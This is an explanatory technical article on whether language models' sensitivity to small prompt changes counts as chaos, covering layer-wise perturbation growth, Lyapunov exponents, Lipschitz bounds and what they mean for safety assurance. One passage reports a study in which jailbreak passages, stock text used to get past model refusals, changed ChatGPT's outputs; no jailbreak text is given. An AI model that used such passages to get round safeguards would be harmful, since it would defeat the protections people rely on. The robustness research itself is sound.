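# Is prompt sensitivity in language models chaotic, and does it matter for safety assurance?

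## Background: language models, small changes to their input, and what chaos means

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces a reply one short piece at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents are all built on this operation. Details of the prompt that mean nothing to a human reader can change the reply. For example, adding a space or a greeting, or using a different answer format, sometimes turns a "yes" into a "no". Prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes when the prompt changes but its meaning does not.

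Some researchers describe this sensitivity as chaos, the mathematical property that limits weather forecasts. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, report "hallmark signatures of chaos" in the text and internal states of language models. Others attribute much of the sensitivity to faulty scoring or to engineering problems that developers could fix.

The dispute matters for assurance, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a language model, the evidence often includes a sampling-based safety claim, in which testers run a set of prompts, count the failures and infer that the failure rate is below some level. If a stray space can flip the answer to a test prompt, it is not obvious what the test implies about untested prompts. The two questions are whether prompt sensitivity is chaotic in the technical sense and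 how it affects safety claims that rest on sampled prompts. Answering "no" to the first would not settle the second, because a system can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to chaos.

### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) mainly uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and an embedding of 896 numbers for each.

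The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the numbers at every token position, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the ones before it. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. It ends in a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. To turn logits into probabilities, the software divides each one by a number T, the temperature, and applies the softmax function:

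p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens have non-negligible probability, "yes" with a logit of 5.0, "no" with 4.9 and "unclear" with 2.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 51%, 46% and 3%. Lowering the temperature makes "yes" more likely, and its probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always picks the token with the highest logit. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 0.1. A disturbance that lowers the logit of "yes" by 0.06 and raises that of "no" by 0.06 reverses the greedy choice, although it changes their probabilities at T = 1 by only about 3 percentage points each.

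The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. This feedback is why generation can be thought of as a process that unfolds over time. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) describes each step as drawing the next token from the softmax probabilities for the current text and appending it, so the "state" of the system is the entire text so far. Jaca and colleagues instead define the state as a fixed-length window over the model's internal numbers, which drops its oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. A text that only grows can never return to an earlier state, even when the model is stuck repeating one sentence, so Farid identifies loops from the recent tokens alone.

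### Four kinds of small change

Experimenters disturb this process in several ways, and a result about one kind of disturbance does not automatically carry over to another.

The most familiar change is to the wording or format of the prompt. Such edits are discrete, because even the smallest one replaces at least one token and its whole embedding. People must also judge whether the meaning has stayed the same, which is easy for a trailing space and harder for a paraphrase.

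Researchers who want to control the size of a disturbance alter the embedding values directly. Jaca and colleagues add random numbers to the prompt's embeddings and fix the overall size of the addition, which they can make as small as they like. This suits the mathematics of chaos, which concerns very small differences. However, the altered embeddings generally match no token in the vocabulary, so no user could type them.

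Rounding can change a model's computation even when the prompt stays the same. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, rounds to 1.00, then repeats this with the second 0.004 and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A forward pass contains an enormous number of such sums, and the hardware may order them differently from one run to the next.

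The sampler makes its random draws after the model has computed the probabilities. Above temperature zero, it can therefore pick "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, even if the probabilities are identical. The draw changes neither the input nor the forward pass, so "perturbation" here excludes it and covers only changes to wording, format, embedding values and rounding. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator repeats the draws, and greedy decoding removes them.

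### What chaos means

Mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition of chaos, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), but the main ingredients are not in dispute. The motion is deterministic: the same state always has the same future. It is bounded, which means that it stays within a limited region. It never settles into a repeating cycle. And it is sensitive to initial conditions, so that two trajectories that start almost together separate, with a gap that grows exponentially on average:

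d(t) ≈ d(0)·exp(λt)

Here d(0) is the gap at the start, d(t) is the gap after t steps, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate of separation. Neighbouring trajectories converge when λ is negative and diverge when it is positive. When they diverge, the gap reaches some size D that an observer cares about after t ≈ ln(D/d(0))/λ steps. Because this time depends on the logarithm of the starting gap, even a great improvement in the precision of the starting point adds only a little time.

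The formula can hold only while the gap between trajectories is small compared with the region that confines the motion, because the gap cannot grow larger than the region. Exponential growth inside a bounded region therefore needs both stretching, which pulls neighbouring trajectories apart, and folding, which keeps bringing them back into the region.

A positive exponent is not enough for chaos without folding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example x → 1.1x, where every gap grows by a tenth at each step, so λ = ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The values never repeat, but they head towards infinity, and no one would call that chaos. The same entry warns against overly simple tests, because an analyst can fit an exponential curve to almost any growing error. Text is also difficult to test for chaos because tokens are discrete, while the usual definition assumes gaps that can shrink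 towards zero.

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist, brought the phenomenon to wide attention. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) found that in bounded systems, solutions that never repeat are ordinarily unstable to small modifications. According to the American Physical Society, he had come across the effect by accident when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that rounded the stored value .506127 to .506. Within a few simulated months, the new run had lost all resemblance to the old one. The butterfly came later, in the title of his 1972 lecture on whether a flap of wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The 1963 paper did not use the word "chaos" either, according to *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* in Science News.

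### A worked example: the logistic map

The logistic map is a simple example of chaos. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.2, the sequence begins 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219, 0.5854, 0.9708. The values always stay between 0 and 1, and from almost every starting point the sequence never repeats.

Its Lyapunov exponent is exactly ln 2, about 0.693, as a change of variable shows. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1−x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step of the map doubles the angle θ. This doubling is the stretching, and the folding comes from the squared sine, which takes every angle to a value between 0 and 1.

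The gap between two nearby starting points therefore doubles at each step on average. A gap of one millionth reaches order one in about 20 steps, because 2 to the power 20 is about a million. After that, knowing one sequence doesn't help predict the other. Starting with a gap ten times smaller delays this by only log₂10, or about 3.3, steps. A computer that carries sixteen digits loses all of them after about 53 steps.

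The gap doubles only on average. A single step multiplies a small gap by |4−8x|, which can be anything from 0 to 4. Along the sequence from 0.2, the first six factors are 2.4, 1.12, 3.37, 1.69, 2.58 and 0.68. The sixth step shrinks the gap, and after all six a gap of one millionth has grown to about 27 millionths, where steady doubling would have made it 64 millionths. An experimenter who watched only a few steps could badly misjudge the exponent.

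Chaos also depends on the constant in the formula. With 3.3 in place of the 4, the same formula settles into an alternation between about 0.479 and 0.824, and a small gap near that cycle shrinks to less than a third of its size every two steps. The formula is still nonlinear, so neither the form of an equation nor the nonlinearity of a neural network is enough to establish chaos. Establishing it requires measuring or proving what happens to the gaps.

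### Three things that look like chaos

Chaos is different from randomness, though people often confuse the two. A chaotic system started twice from exactly the same state does the same thing both times, whereas a random one may not. If a model at temperature 1 gives two different answers to the same prompt, random sampling explains the difference, without any small change having to grow into a large one. A study of prompt sensitivity that leaves sampling on therefore has to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and subtract that variation.

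Large amplification is different from chaos. A device that multiplies its input by 1,000 turns a difference of one millionth into one thousandth and stops there. Reducing the input difference to a tenth also reduces the output difference to a tenth, whereas in a chaotic system it only delays the separation. A forward pass resembles the amplifier in one respect, which is that its stretching of a perturbation ends. It has a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 by Farid's count, and a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a set of inputs, can in principle limit how much they stretch a perturbation in total. Because the number of layers is finite, Farid replaces the usual Lyapunov exponent, which is defined over unlimited time, with a finite-time version when treating depth in the network as time.

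Thresholds can also enlarge small differences or erase them. Rounding to the nearest whole number sends 0.4999 to 0 and 0.5001 to 1, but sends both 0.2 and 0.3 to 0. If inputs are spread evenly around a threshold, a perturbation ten times smaller will push them across it about a tenth as often, but the jump will be just as large when it does. Greedy decoding has such a threshold at every token. While the logit margin exceeds the disturbance, two runs append the same token. Once it does not, they append different tokens, and their later forward passes process different text.

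None of this rules out chaos in generated text. The logistic map also widens the gap between two values by at most a factor of four per step, and its chaos comes entirely from feeding the output back in, which generation does too. But generation feeds back a single chosen token. Jones removed that choice by building a loop in which the model reads a fixed prompt followed by one embedding, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their next-token probabilities. Each new average replaces the last. Depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector added inside the network, this loop either repeats itself or becomes chaotic, with positive exponents measured over finite runs. Rounding differences between runs grow in the chaotic loops and mostly do not grow in the repeating ones. So a trained language model can be part of a system that is chaotic in the strict sense. But Jones says explicitly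 that ordinary sampled generation, in which the text grows, is a different system, and his result cannot replace a measurement there.

### How the butterfly reached prompting

The analogy entered the study of prompts in January 2024 with *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), at the University of Southern California, tested whether trivial choices in a prompt change the labels a language model assigns to text. They gave 11 tasks, including judging grammar, spotting sarcasm and answering reading questions, to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) and three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They tried 24 variations of each prompt at temperature zero. Their baseline prompt asked for the answer as a Python list, and they counted how many of 11,000 predictions differed from those the baseline produced.

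Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 labels, or nearly 5%. This test could not apply to Llama, because its software strips such spaces before the model reads the prompt. Specifying an output format, rather than leaving it unspecified, changed at least 10% of predictions. Jailbreaks, which are stock passages that people use to get past a model's refusals, had the largest effects. With two of them, ChatGPT gave invalid responses, mostly refusals, about 90% of the time, even though the questions were harmless.

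The smallest edits barely changed ChatGPT's accuracy. It scored 78.6% with the baseline prompt, 78.5% with a leading space and 78.4% with a trailing one. A tenth of a percentage point is 11 labels out of 11,000. Hundreds of labels had changed, but the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right had almost cancelled out. Accuracy changed much more in the smallest Llama model, where promising a $10 tip raised it from 41.8% to 52.6%. The ChatGPT figures are more instructive for assurance because a failure rate is also an average. It can hold steady while the individual cases that fail change, which matters to someone who depends on one particular answer.

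Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to zero to make the outputs deterministic, but if identical requests still gave different answers, the count of 500 changes would include that variation. They also checked whether the comments whose toxicity label kept changing were the ones human annotators disagreed about, and found that they mostly were not. The correlation for ChatGPT was −0.23 across all variations and 0.12 for the minor edits alone. This does little to rule out a threshold explanation, because disagreement among annotators doesn't measure the model's logit margin.

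Salinas and Morstatter used the butterfly in their paper's title as a figure of speech, and the main text makes no use of chaos theory. VentureBeat's *Why LLMs are vulnerable to the butterfly effect* passed the phrase on to a wider audience as a comparison with that theory. The experiment could not have supported the use of chaos theory, because it compared only final labels, most of them a word or two long, and calculating a Lyapunov exponent requires measuring how the gap between two runs changes from step to step.

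## How a small change grows or shrinks inside one forward pass

An extra space in a prompt, or a small number added to an embedding, gives the network slightly different numbers to start from. Each layer then stretches, shrinks or rotates the difference. Researchers track the difference by running both inputs and subtracting one set of activations from the other after every layer.

A layer's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, turns a small input difference δx into an output difference of about J·δx. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any perturbation, so a norm above 1 means only that some perturbations grow. Suppose a layer handles only two numbers, doubling any change in the first and halving any change in the second. Its Jacobian has a spectral norm of 2, but a change in the second number alone still shrinks.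 For a perturbation in a random direction, the squared stretch averages (4 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.1, which corresponds to a stretch of about 1.5.

### What each part of a block does

In most language models, each layer is a transformer block with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each part takes a normalized copy of the numbers at every token position, computes an update F from it, and adds that update to the original numbers: x → x + F(Norm(x)). The running total is called the residual stream.

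Attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. Jaca and colleagues write the output of one attention unit as Y = AXW, where X holds the vectors at all positions, A holds the attention weights and W is a fixed matrix from training. A small change in X then has two effects:

δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W

The δA term is changed routing, in which positions draw on different parts of the text than before. The δX term is fixed mixing, in which the same attention weights average the altered vectors.

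Routing is much more sensitive to small score changes when attention is evenly split than when one position has nearly all the weight. Suppose a position divides its attention between two others, whose vectors contribute 10 and −10. If both have the same score, the output is 0. Raising the first score by 0.1 moves the weights to 52.5% and 47.5%, and the output to 0.5. If the first score is already 10 points ahead, the same rise changes the output by less than 0.0001. Jaca and colleagues measured how evenly attention was spread in practice, on a scale from 0 (all the weight on one position) to 1 (evenly spread). The value fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.8, so routing remained responsive throughout.

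They also argue that fixed mixing cannot amplify a perturbation beyond the factor W contributes, because an average of several changes is never larger than the largest of them. This holds at any single position but not across the whole text. If N later positions all copy the same altered vector, the total change is √N times as long as the original change, even with no change in routing. Jaca and colleagues found that the spectral norm of attention over the whole text was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly as √N. They consider this consistent with the nonlinear routing term, but plain copying would produce the same scaling.

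The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In the models tested, it computes two lists of numbers from the same vector, uses one list to scale the entries of the other, and maps the product back to the original size. A perturbation changes both lists. The spectral norm again exceeded 1 at every layer. The average squared stretch exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers, and both measures rose towards the end of the network.

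Normalization works against this growth. It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so the result always has the same length. This removes the part of a perturbation that points along the vector itself (the radial component), so (3, 4) and (3.3, 4.4) become identical. The division also rescales the rest of the perturbation. The root-mean-square size of (3, 4) is about 3.5, so a sideways change of 0.5 becomes 0.14. The same change to (30, 40) becomes 0.014. The more the earlier layers have enlarged the vector, the more the division shrinks the perturbation, but it enlarges the perturbation when the vector's root-mean-square size is below 1.

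The residual connection adds the update to the original vector, so it preserves the radial component that normalization removed from the copy. The Jacobian of this sum is I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of the attention or feed-forward part, including its normalization. Whether a perturbation grows depends on the direction of that part's response to it. If the response is half as long as the perturbation, the total is 1.5 times the original when the two point the same way, half of it when they point in opposite directions, and about 1.12 times when they are at right angles. The spectral norms of the parts are therefore not enough to predict how a perturbation changes in size across a whole block.

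### From the first layer to the last

Jaca and colleagues measured the combined effect directly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open reasoning model with 28 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers. Their experiments used perturbations between 0.00025 and 0.0005 in length, small enough to leave the first generated token unchanged. For the layer-by-layer test, they altered a single token's vector and tracked the difference through the network. They got qualitatively identical layer-level results with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

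The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The paper interprets the plateau as the stage where the model mixes information from across the context, and the late contraction as the model committing to a next token. Steady exponential growth would instead multiply the difference by about the same factor at every layer.

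They also varied the length r of the initial perturbation and found that its size in the plateau was proportional to r raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 would mean the response is proportional, so halving the perturbation at the input would halve it in the middle of the network. At 0.993, a perturbation ten times smaller at the input is 9.8 times smaller in the middle. This exponent is not a Lyapunov exponent. The relation fails only for the smallest perturbations, where rounding limits how small the difference in the middle can get.

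A proportional response is not evidence for or against chaos, because any smooth function responds proportionally to a small enough change, and so does a chaotic system over a fixed number of steps. In the logistic map, for example, doubling a tiny starting gap also doubles the gap after six steps. The measurement does show that, for perturbations of this size, the first part of the network behaves like an amplifier with a fixed gain. The perturbation does not cross any threshold there that would make the response jump.

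### The edge of chaos

The idea of treating depth in a network as time, and asking whether the motion through it is chaotic, is older than today's language models. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks with random weights and very wide layers. They calculated the average factor χ by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small random perturbation:

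χ = σ² · E[φ′(√q·z)²]

Here σ² sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the function that each neuron applies to its input, q is the typical squared size of those inputs, and E averages over a standard normal variable z. Large weights raise χ, while saturated neurons, whose output barely responds to their input, lower it.

Nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer if χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if χ is above 1 (the chaotic phase). After 20 layers, a perturbation grows on average to about 2.6 times its original length if χ is 1.1, and shrinks to about a third of it if χ is 0.9. Poole and colleagues connected the logarithm of χ to the Lyapunov exponent, but added that the motion ends after a finite number of layers, which makes it "a form of transient chaos".

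The boundary at χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how deep into a random network information about the relation between two inputs can travel, and found that this depth becomes infinite at the boundary. Far from the boundary, a deep network either makes all inputs look alike or makes similar inputs look unrelated, which leaves little information for training to use. Many researchers therefore consider the edge of chaos desirable for a network.

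These calculations concerned networks without residual connections. According to Jaca and colleagues, *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) showed that residual connections soften the transition and turn exponential growth or decay into polynomial change. If a perturbation grows as the square of the depth L, its average exponential rate is 2·ln(L)/L, which tends to zero as layers are added. At 32 layers the rate is still about 0.22, so a measurement at that depth would be positive even though the long-run Lyapunov exponent is zero.

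### Networks that repeat one layer

Some experimental transformers apply the same layer repeatedly, so a Lyapunov exponent has its usual meaning for them. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) studies networks of this kind that consist of attention, normalization and a residual connection, and that receive the original input again on every loop. These networks have no feed-forward part, no encoding of token order and no mask to stop positions from drawing on later ones. Ordinary language models have all three, and they use each layer only once per forward pass.

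Tomihari and Karakida trained the networks mainly to solve Sudoku puzzles. Only models with normalization reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered around zero. Their largest exponent was slightly positive, at about 0.1, compared with 0.196 ± 0.016 in a language model with 96 million parameters. An exponent of 0.1 means that the fastest-growing difference increases by about 10% per loop, or roughly fivefold over the 16 loops they used for the estimate.

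The exponent correlates with accuracy, but part of that correlation may come from differences in training. The models without normalization were so unstable that Tomihari and Karakida trained them for only one pass through the data, whereas the normalized Sudoku models had 100 passes. The exponent estimates also came from 16 loops on a single randomly selected input, which is a short run for estimating a long-run rate.

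To check for chaos more directly, they ran a model for 128 loops, added a small random perturbation and followed both versions for another 10,000 loops. They report that the distance between the two versions increased exponentially. They recorded 300 points, or about one every 33 loops. At an exponent of 0.1, the distance grows a thousandfold in about 69 loops, so only two or three points would fall within that period. The run is therefore good evidence that the two versions separate and stay apart, but weaker evidence of how fast they separate. The test still fits the definition of chaos, because the loop can run for as long as the experimenter likes.

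### Measurements in larger language models

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, went further and concluded that language models are chaotic systems. They defined a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for a perturbation that enters at layer m and comes out at layer n:

λ(m,n) = ln(|δ(n)|/|δ(m)|)/(n − m)

The quasi-Lyapunov exponent is the average growth per layer in the logarithm of a perturbation's size, in the limit of a tiny perturbation. It is called "quasi" because each layer applies a different function and the number of layers is finite.

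Their experiment covered a single step of this process. In a 40-layer model from the Qwen family, given the input "Cats are animals", they changed one number in one token's vector at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39. They then compared the resulting change in each number at the next layer with the original change. They labelled a position divergent if its change was larger than the original and convergent if it was smaller. Early layers mostly converged, and deep layers showed pronounced divergence.

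These labels do not show whether the perturbation as a whole grew. The model's vectors have 5,120 entries. If each entry changed by only 2% of the original change, every position would count as convergent, yet the whole difference would be about 1.4 times as long as before. The depth pattern also appears to conflict with the late contraction that Jaca and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different models and measures, and Jaca and colleagues did find that the feed-forward part alone stretches more in late layers. The results may therefore be compatible, but neither study settles the matter.

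As a second piece of evidence, Li and colleagues set the 5% of activations closest to zero to exactly zero at every layer, and the model's accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They describe this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but a test of that would change the starting point once and then leave the system alone. Their intervention interferes with the computation at all 40 layers, and repeated interference could make even a non-chaotic system fail.

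*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) gives a more detailed picture, though it doesn't calculate Lyapunov exponents. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples, and multiplied them together to see how a perturbation at the first layer reaches the last. Perturbations became concentrated in a few directions. The effective number of directions that carried through the whole network was 6.7 in Llama (whose vectors have 4,096 numbers), 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo.

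Training creates this funnel. Fernando and Guitchounts could repeat the analysis on the untrained OLMo network, where the effective number of directions was about 326. Theories of random networks therefore leave out an important feature of trained networks.

The funnel also means the direction of a perturbation can matter as much as its size. If a network responded equally to seven directions out of 4,096 and ignored the rest, a perturbation along one of the seven would have about 24 times the effect of a typical random perturbation of the same length. Experiments that add random noise could then badly underestimate the effect of a carefully chosen change.

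Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians for a context of one token. With only one position to attend to, the attention weight is always 1, so the routing term is exactly zero. The results therefore describe how a perturbation travels up through the layers at one position, but not how it spreads to other positions or changes what they attend to.

### Why growth across layers is not yet chaos

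A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, each with different weights. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the motion through the layers non-autonomous, meaning the rule changes from step to step. An analyst can still divide the logarithm of a perturbation's total growth by the number of layers. The result summarizes how much this network amplifies the perturbation, but it can't predict long-run behavior because the pass ends at the last layer.

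Short-run growth rates also don't reliably indicate what a longer run would do. For example, a rule that turns the pair (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) takes a perturbation of (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125). The average growth rate over these three steps is about 0.67, close to the exponent of the logistic map. But by the tenth step the perturbation has shrunk to about a fifth of its original length, and it keeps roughly halving with each step, so the true exponent is ln 0.5, or −0.69. Mathematicians call matrices that can behave this way non-normal. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the early layers of all three trained models are strongly non-normal, so extrapolating from rapid growth in the first few layers requires particular care.

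Multiplying the spectral norms of successive layers doesn't give the total growth either. It would do so only if the direction that one layer stretches most came out pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama these directions overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

Jaca and colleagues instead argue that a block contains both ingredients of chaos, because attention and the feed-forward part stretch and normalization folds. But some systems that aren't chaotic also stretch and fold. For example, the logistic map with a constant of 3.3 stretches small gaps by as much as 3.3 times at some points, yet still settles into a cycle.

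Experiments on small classifiers suggest a simpler explanation for large local growth: the network has to separate similar inputs that belong to different classes. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks to sort points in a plane into two classes, and calculated the growth rate at each point. High rates formed ridges along the boundary between the classes, where a small shift in the input has to change the answer. As the networks were made deeper, the total growth on the ridges levelled off, because separating the classes takes only a limited amount of amplification. If hundredfold growth is enough, the growth rate per layer is 0.58 in a network of 8 layers and 0.29 in one of 16, and it approaches zero as depth increases.

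A network that Storm and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits was more likely to misclassify images with higher growth rates. On this account, a large growth rate at an input is a sign that a decision boundary is near, and the sensitivity comes from that threshold. But the ridges of high growth rate faded in wider networks, and even the widest networks tested were far narrower than a language model, so the explanation may not fully apply to language models.

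## Mathematical limits on sensitivity: Lipschitz bounds

Measurements show how much a network amplifies perturbations at the inputs tested. They can't rule out a much stronger response at an untested input, which leaves a gap in a safety argument. A Lipschitz bound would fill that gap because it is a proven limit on this amplification for every input in a given set.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f over a set of inputs is the smallest number L for which

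|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y in the set, where the bars denote length. Any number at least as large as L is a Lipschitz bound. The choice of set matters. Over the interval from 0 to 1, the function exp(x) has a constant of about 2.72, its slope at x = 1. Over all numbers it has no finite constant, because it keeps getting steeper.

The local Lipschitz constant measures how strongly a function's output responds to tiny changes around one input, and equals the spectral norm of the Jacobian there. For exp(x) at x = 0, it is 1. The global constant over a ball-shaped region is the supremum of the local constants inside it. Measuring local constants at more inputs can therefore raise the lower bound on the global constant, but an upper bound requires a proof.

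The usual proof bounds a model's sensitivity by multiplying the bounds for its layers. If one layer stretches differences by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair stretches them by at most 6. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) applies this rule to transformers, where adding a residual connection to a part with Lipschitz constant L gives a constant of 1 + L. Even if every part has a constant of 1, the bound doubles at each residual connection. A model with 28 layers has 56 residual connections, so its bound is 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶.

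The true constant may be far below this product, since Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions that successive layers of Llama stretch most align only about as well as chance would predict. Calculating the constant exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers generally settle for upper bounds.

### From a bound to a stable radius

A Lipschitz bound and a logit margin together give a distance that the prompt embeddings can move without changing the greedy choice. Suppose the map from prompt embeddings to logits has Lipschitz bound L, and the top two logits differ by m. A perturbation of length r then changes the logit vector by at most L·r.

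The most efficient way to close the margin is to lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by the same amount s. This narrows the gap by 2s, while the list of logits moves a distance of √(s² + s²) = √2·s. The gap therefore changes by at most √2 times the distance the logits move, or √2·L·r. The top token stays on top as long as this is less than m, which means

r < m/(√2·L)

With m = 2 and L = 100, the radius is about 0.014. The bound has to hold throughout the ball of that radius, so a local constant measured only at the prompt is not enough. A small L does not guarantee a large radius. Dividing every logit by 100 reduces L from 100 to 1, but it also reduces the margin from 2 to 0.02, so the radius is unchanged.

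This is a simple form of certified robustness, a proof that an output property holds for every input within a stated distance. It suits small changes to embedding values. Jaca and colleagues used perturbations at most 0.0005 long, so at a margin of 2, any Lipschitz bound below about 2,800 would have guaranteed that the first token stayed the same.

Changing a word is different, because embeddings of different tokens lie a fixed distance apart. Suppose the nearest alternative to any token in the prompt is 0.5 away. A ball of radius 0.014 then contains no other prompt of the same length, so the certificate covers only the prompt the tester has already run. The certificate would reach the nearest alternative only if L were below about 2.8. Adding a space can also change the number of tokens and shift the later ones to new positions. The formula does not define a distance between prompts of different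 lengths. Randomized smoothing, which decides by vote over many altered copies of a prompt, is another way to obtain certificates.

### What mathematicians have proved about attention

Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention, which scores pairs of positions by the dot product of their vectors, has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

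The proof sets one position's vector to zero. All its scores are then zero, so it attends equally to every position and outputs their average. Moving the vector slightly away from zero shifts the attention weights, and the output changes faster when the other vectors are more spread out. For example, with three positions holding one number each (0, s and −s) and all the trained weights set to 1, the first output changes (2s² + 1)/3 times as fast as the first input. This is 67 times for s = 10 and 6,667 times for s = 100.

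Kim and colleagues' theorem depends on unbounded inputs. Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over a bounded set, and real language models have bounded inputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the input space is finite. Normalization also limits the size of the vectors that reach attention in each layer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a deployed model can have unlimited sensitivity to small changes in its input.

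Normalization can also greatly enlarge a perturbation, because it divides by a number that may be close to zero. Software usually adds a small constant ε under the square root, which limits the enlargement to a factor of 1/√ε. If ε is 10⁻⁵, one normalization can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of up to about 316, and the product rule gives an upper bound of about 10³⁰ for twelve in a row.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how the constant of attention depends on the number of tokens n when no vector is longer than R. For a single attention unit, they proved

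L ≤ √3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²·R⁴·(4n + 1) + n)

Here ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the spectral norms of two trained matrices. V transforms the vectors that attention averages, and A determines the attention scores. For fixed R, the bound grows as √n. The same growth rate holds when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in models that generate text.

They also proved that the worst case does grow this fast, as long as n is below a threshold that rises exponentially with R² and the strength of the scoring matrix. For the two older language models they examined, BERT and GPT-2, the threshold is at least around 10⁸⁶ tokens, so the threshold never matters in practice. Copying one token to many positions, as described earlier, is one way to produce √n growth.

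On ordinary text, the growth was often slower. Castin and colleagues calculated the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in a GPT-2 network with random weights, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. On inputs designed to be difficult, it grew as √n. If both trends continued from 100 tokens to 10,000, the constant would rise about 3.2-fold for ordinary text and tenfold for the difficult inputs.

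The n^(1/4) rate has been observed but not proved, so it can't serve as a guarantee. In the trained GPT-2, the local constant sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because vector size was correlated with passage length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed. Jaca and colleagues also measured growth close to √N in a newer model, so growth on ordinary text isn't always far below the worst-case rate.

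### Training a transformer to have a small bound

Developers can also build a bound into a model during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this by limiting the spectral norm of the weight matrices after every training step. They also replaced the usual residual sum with a weighted average:

x → ((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·F(x)

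where N is the number of layers. If F has a constant of 1, so does the average, and the bound no longer doubles. They scaled down the attention scores and removed normalization, so that every remaining operation had a finite constant.

The largest models in the study had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. With an enforced Lipschitz bound of 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Relaxing the bound to 10¹¹⁰ raised accuracy to 36.5%. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

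A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate. The radius it implies is so small that adding a perturbation of that size to an ordinary embedding value would leave the stored number unchanged. (Newhouse and colleagues measured size by the largest root-mean-square value at any token position, so their bounds don't fit directly into the radius formula, but converting them would make no practical difference here.)

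The bound is probably also very loose. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, which suggests that this model was operating far from the worst case. But activation size doesn't measure sensitivity, and the proof doesn't show whether the true Lipschitz constant is modest or enormous.

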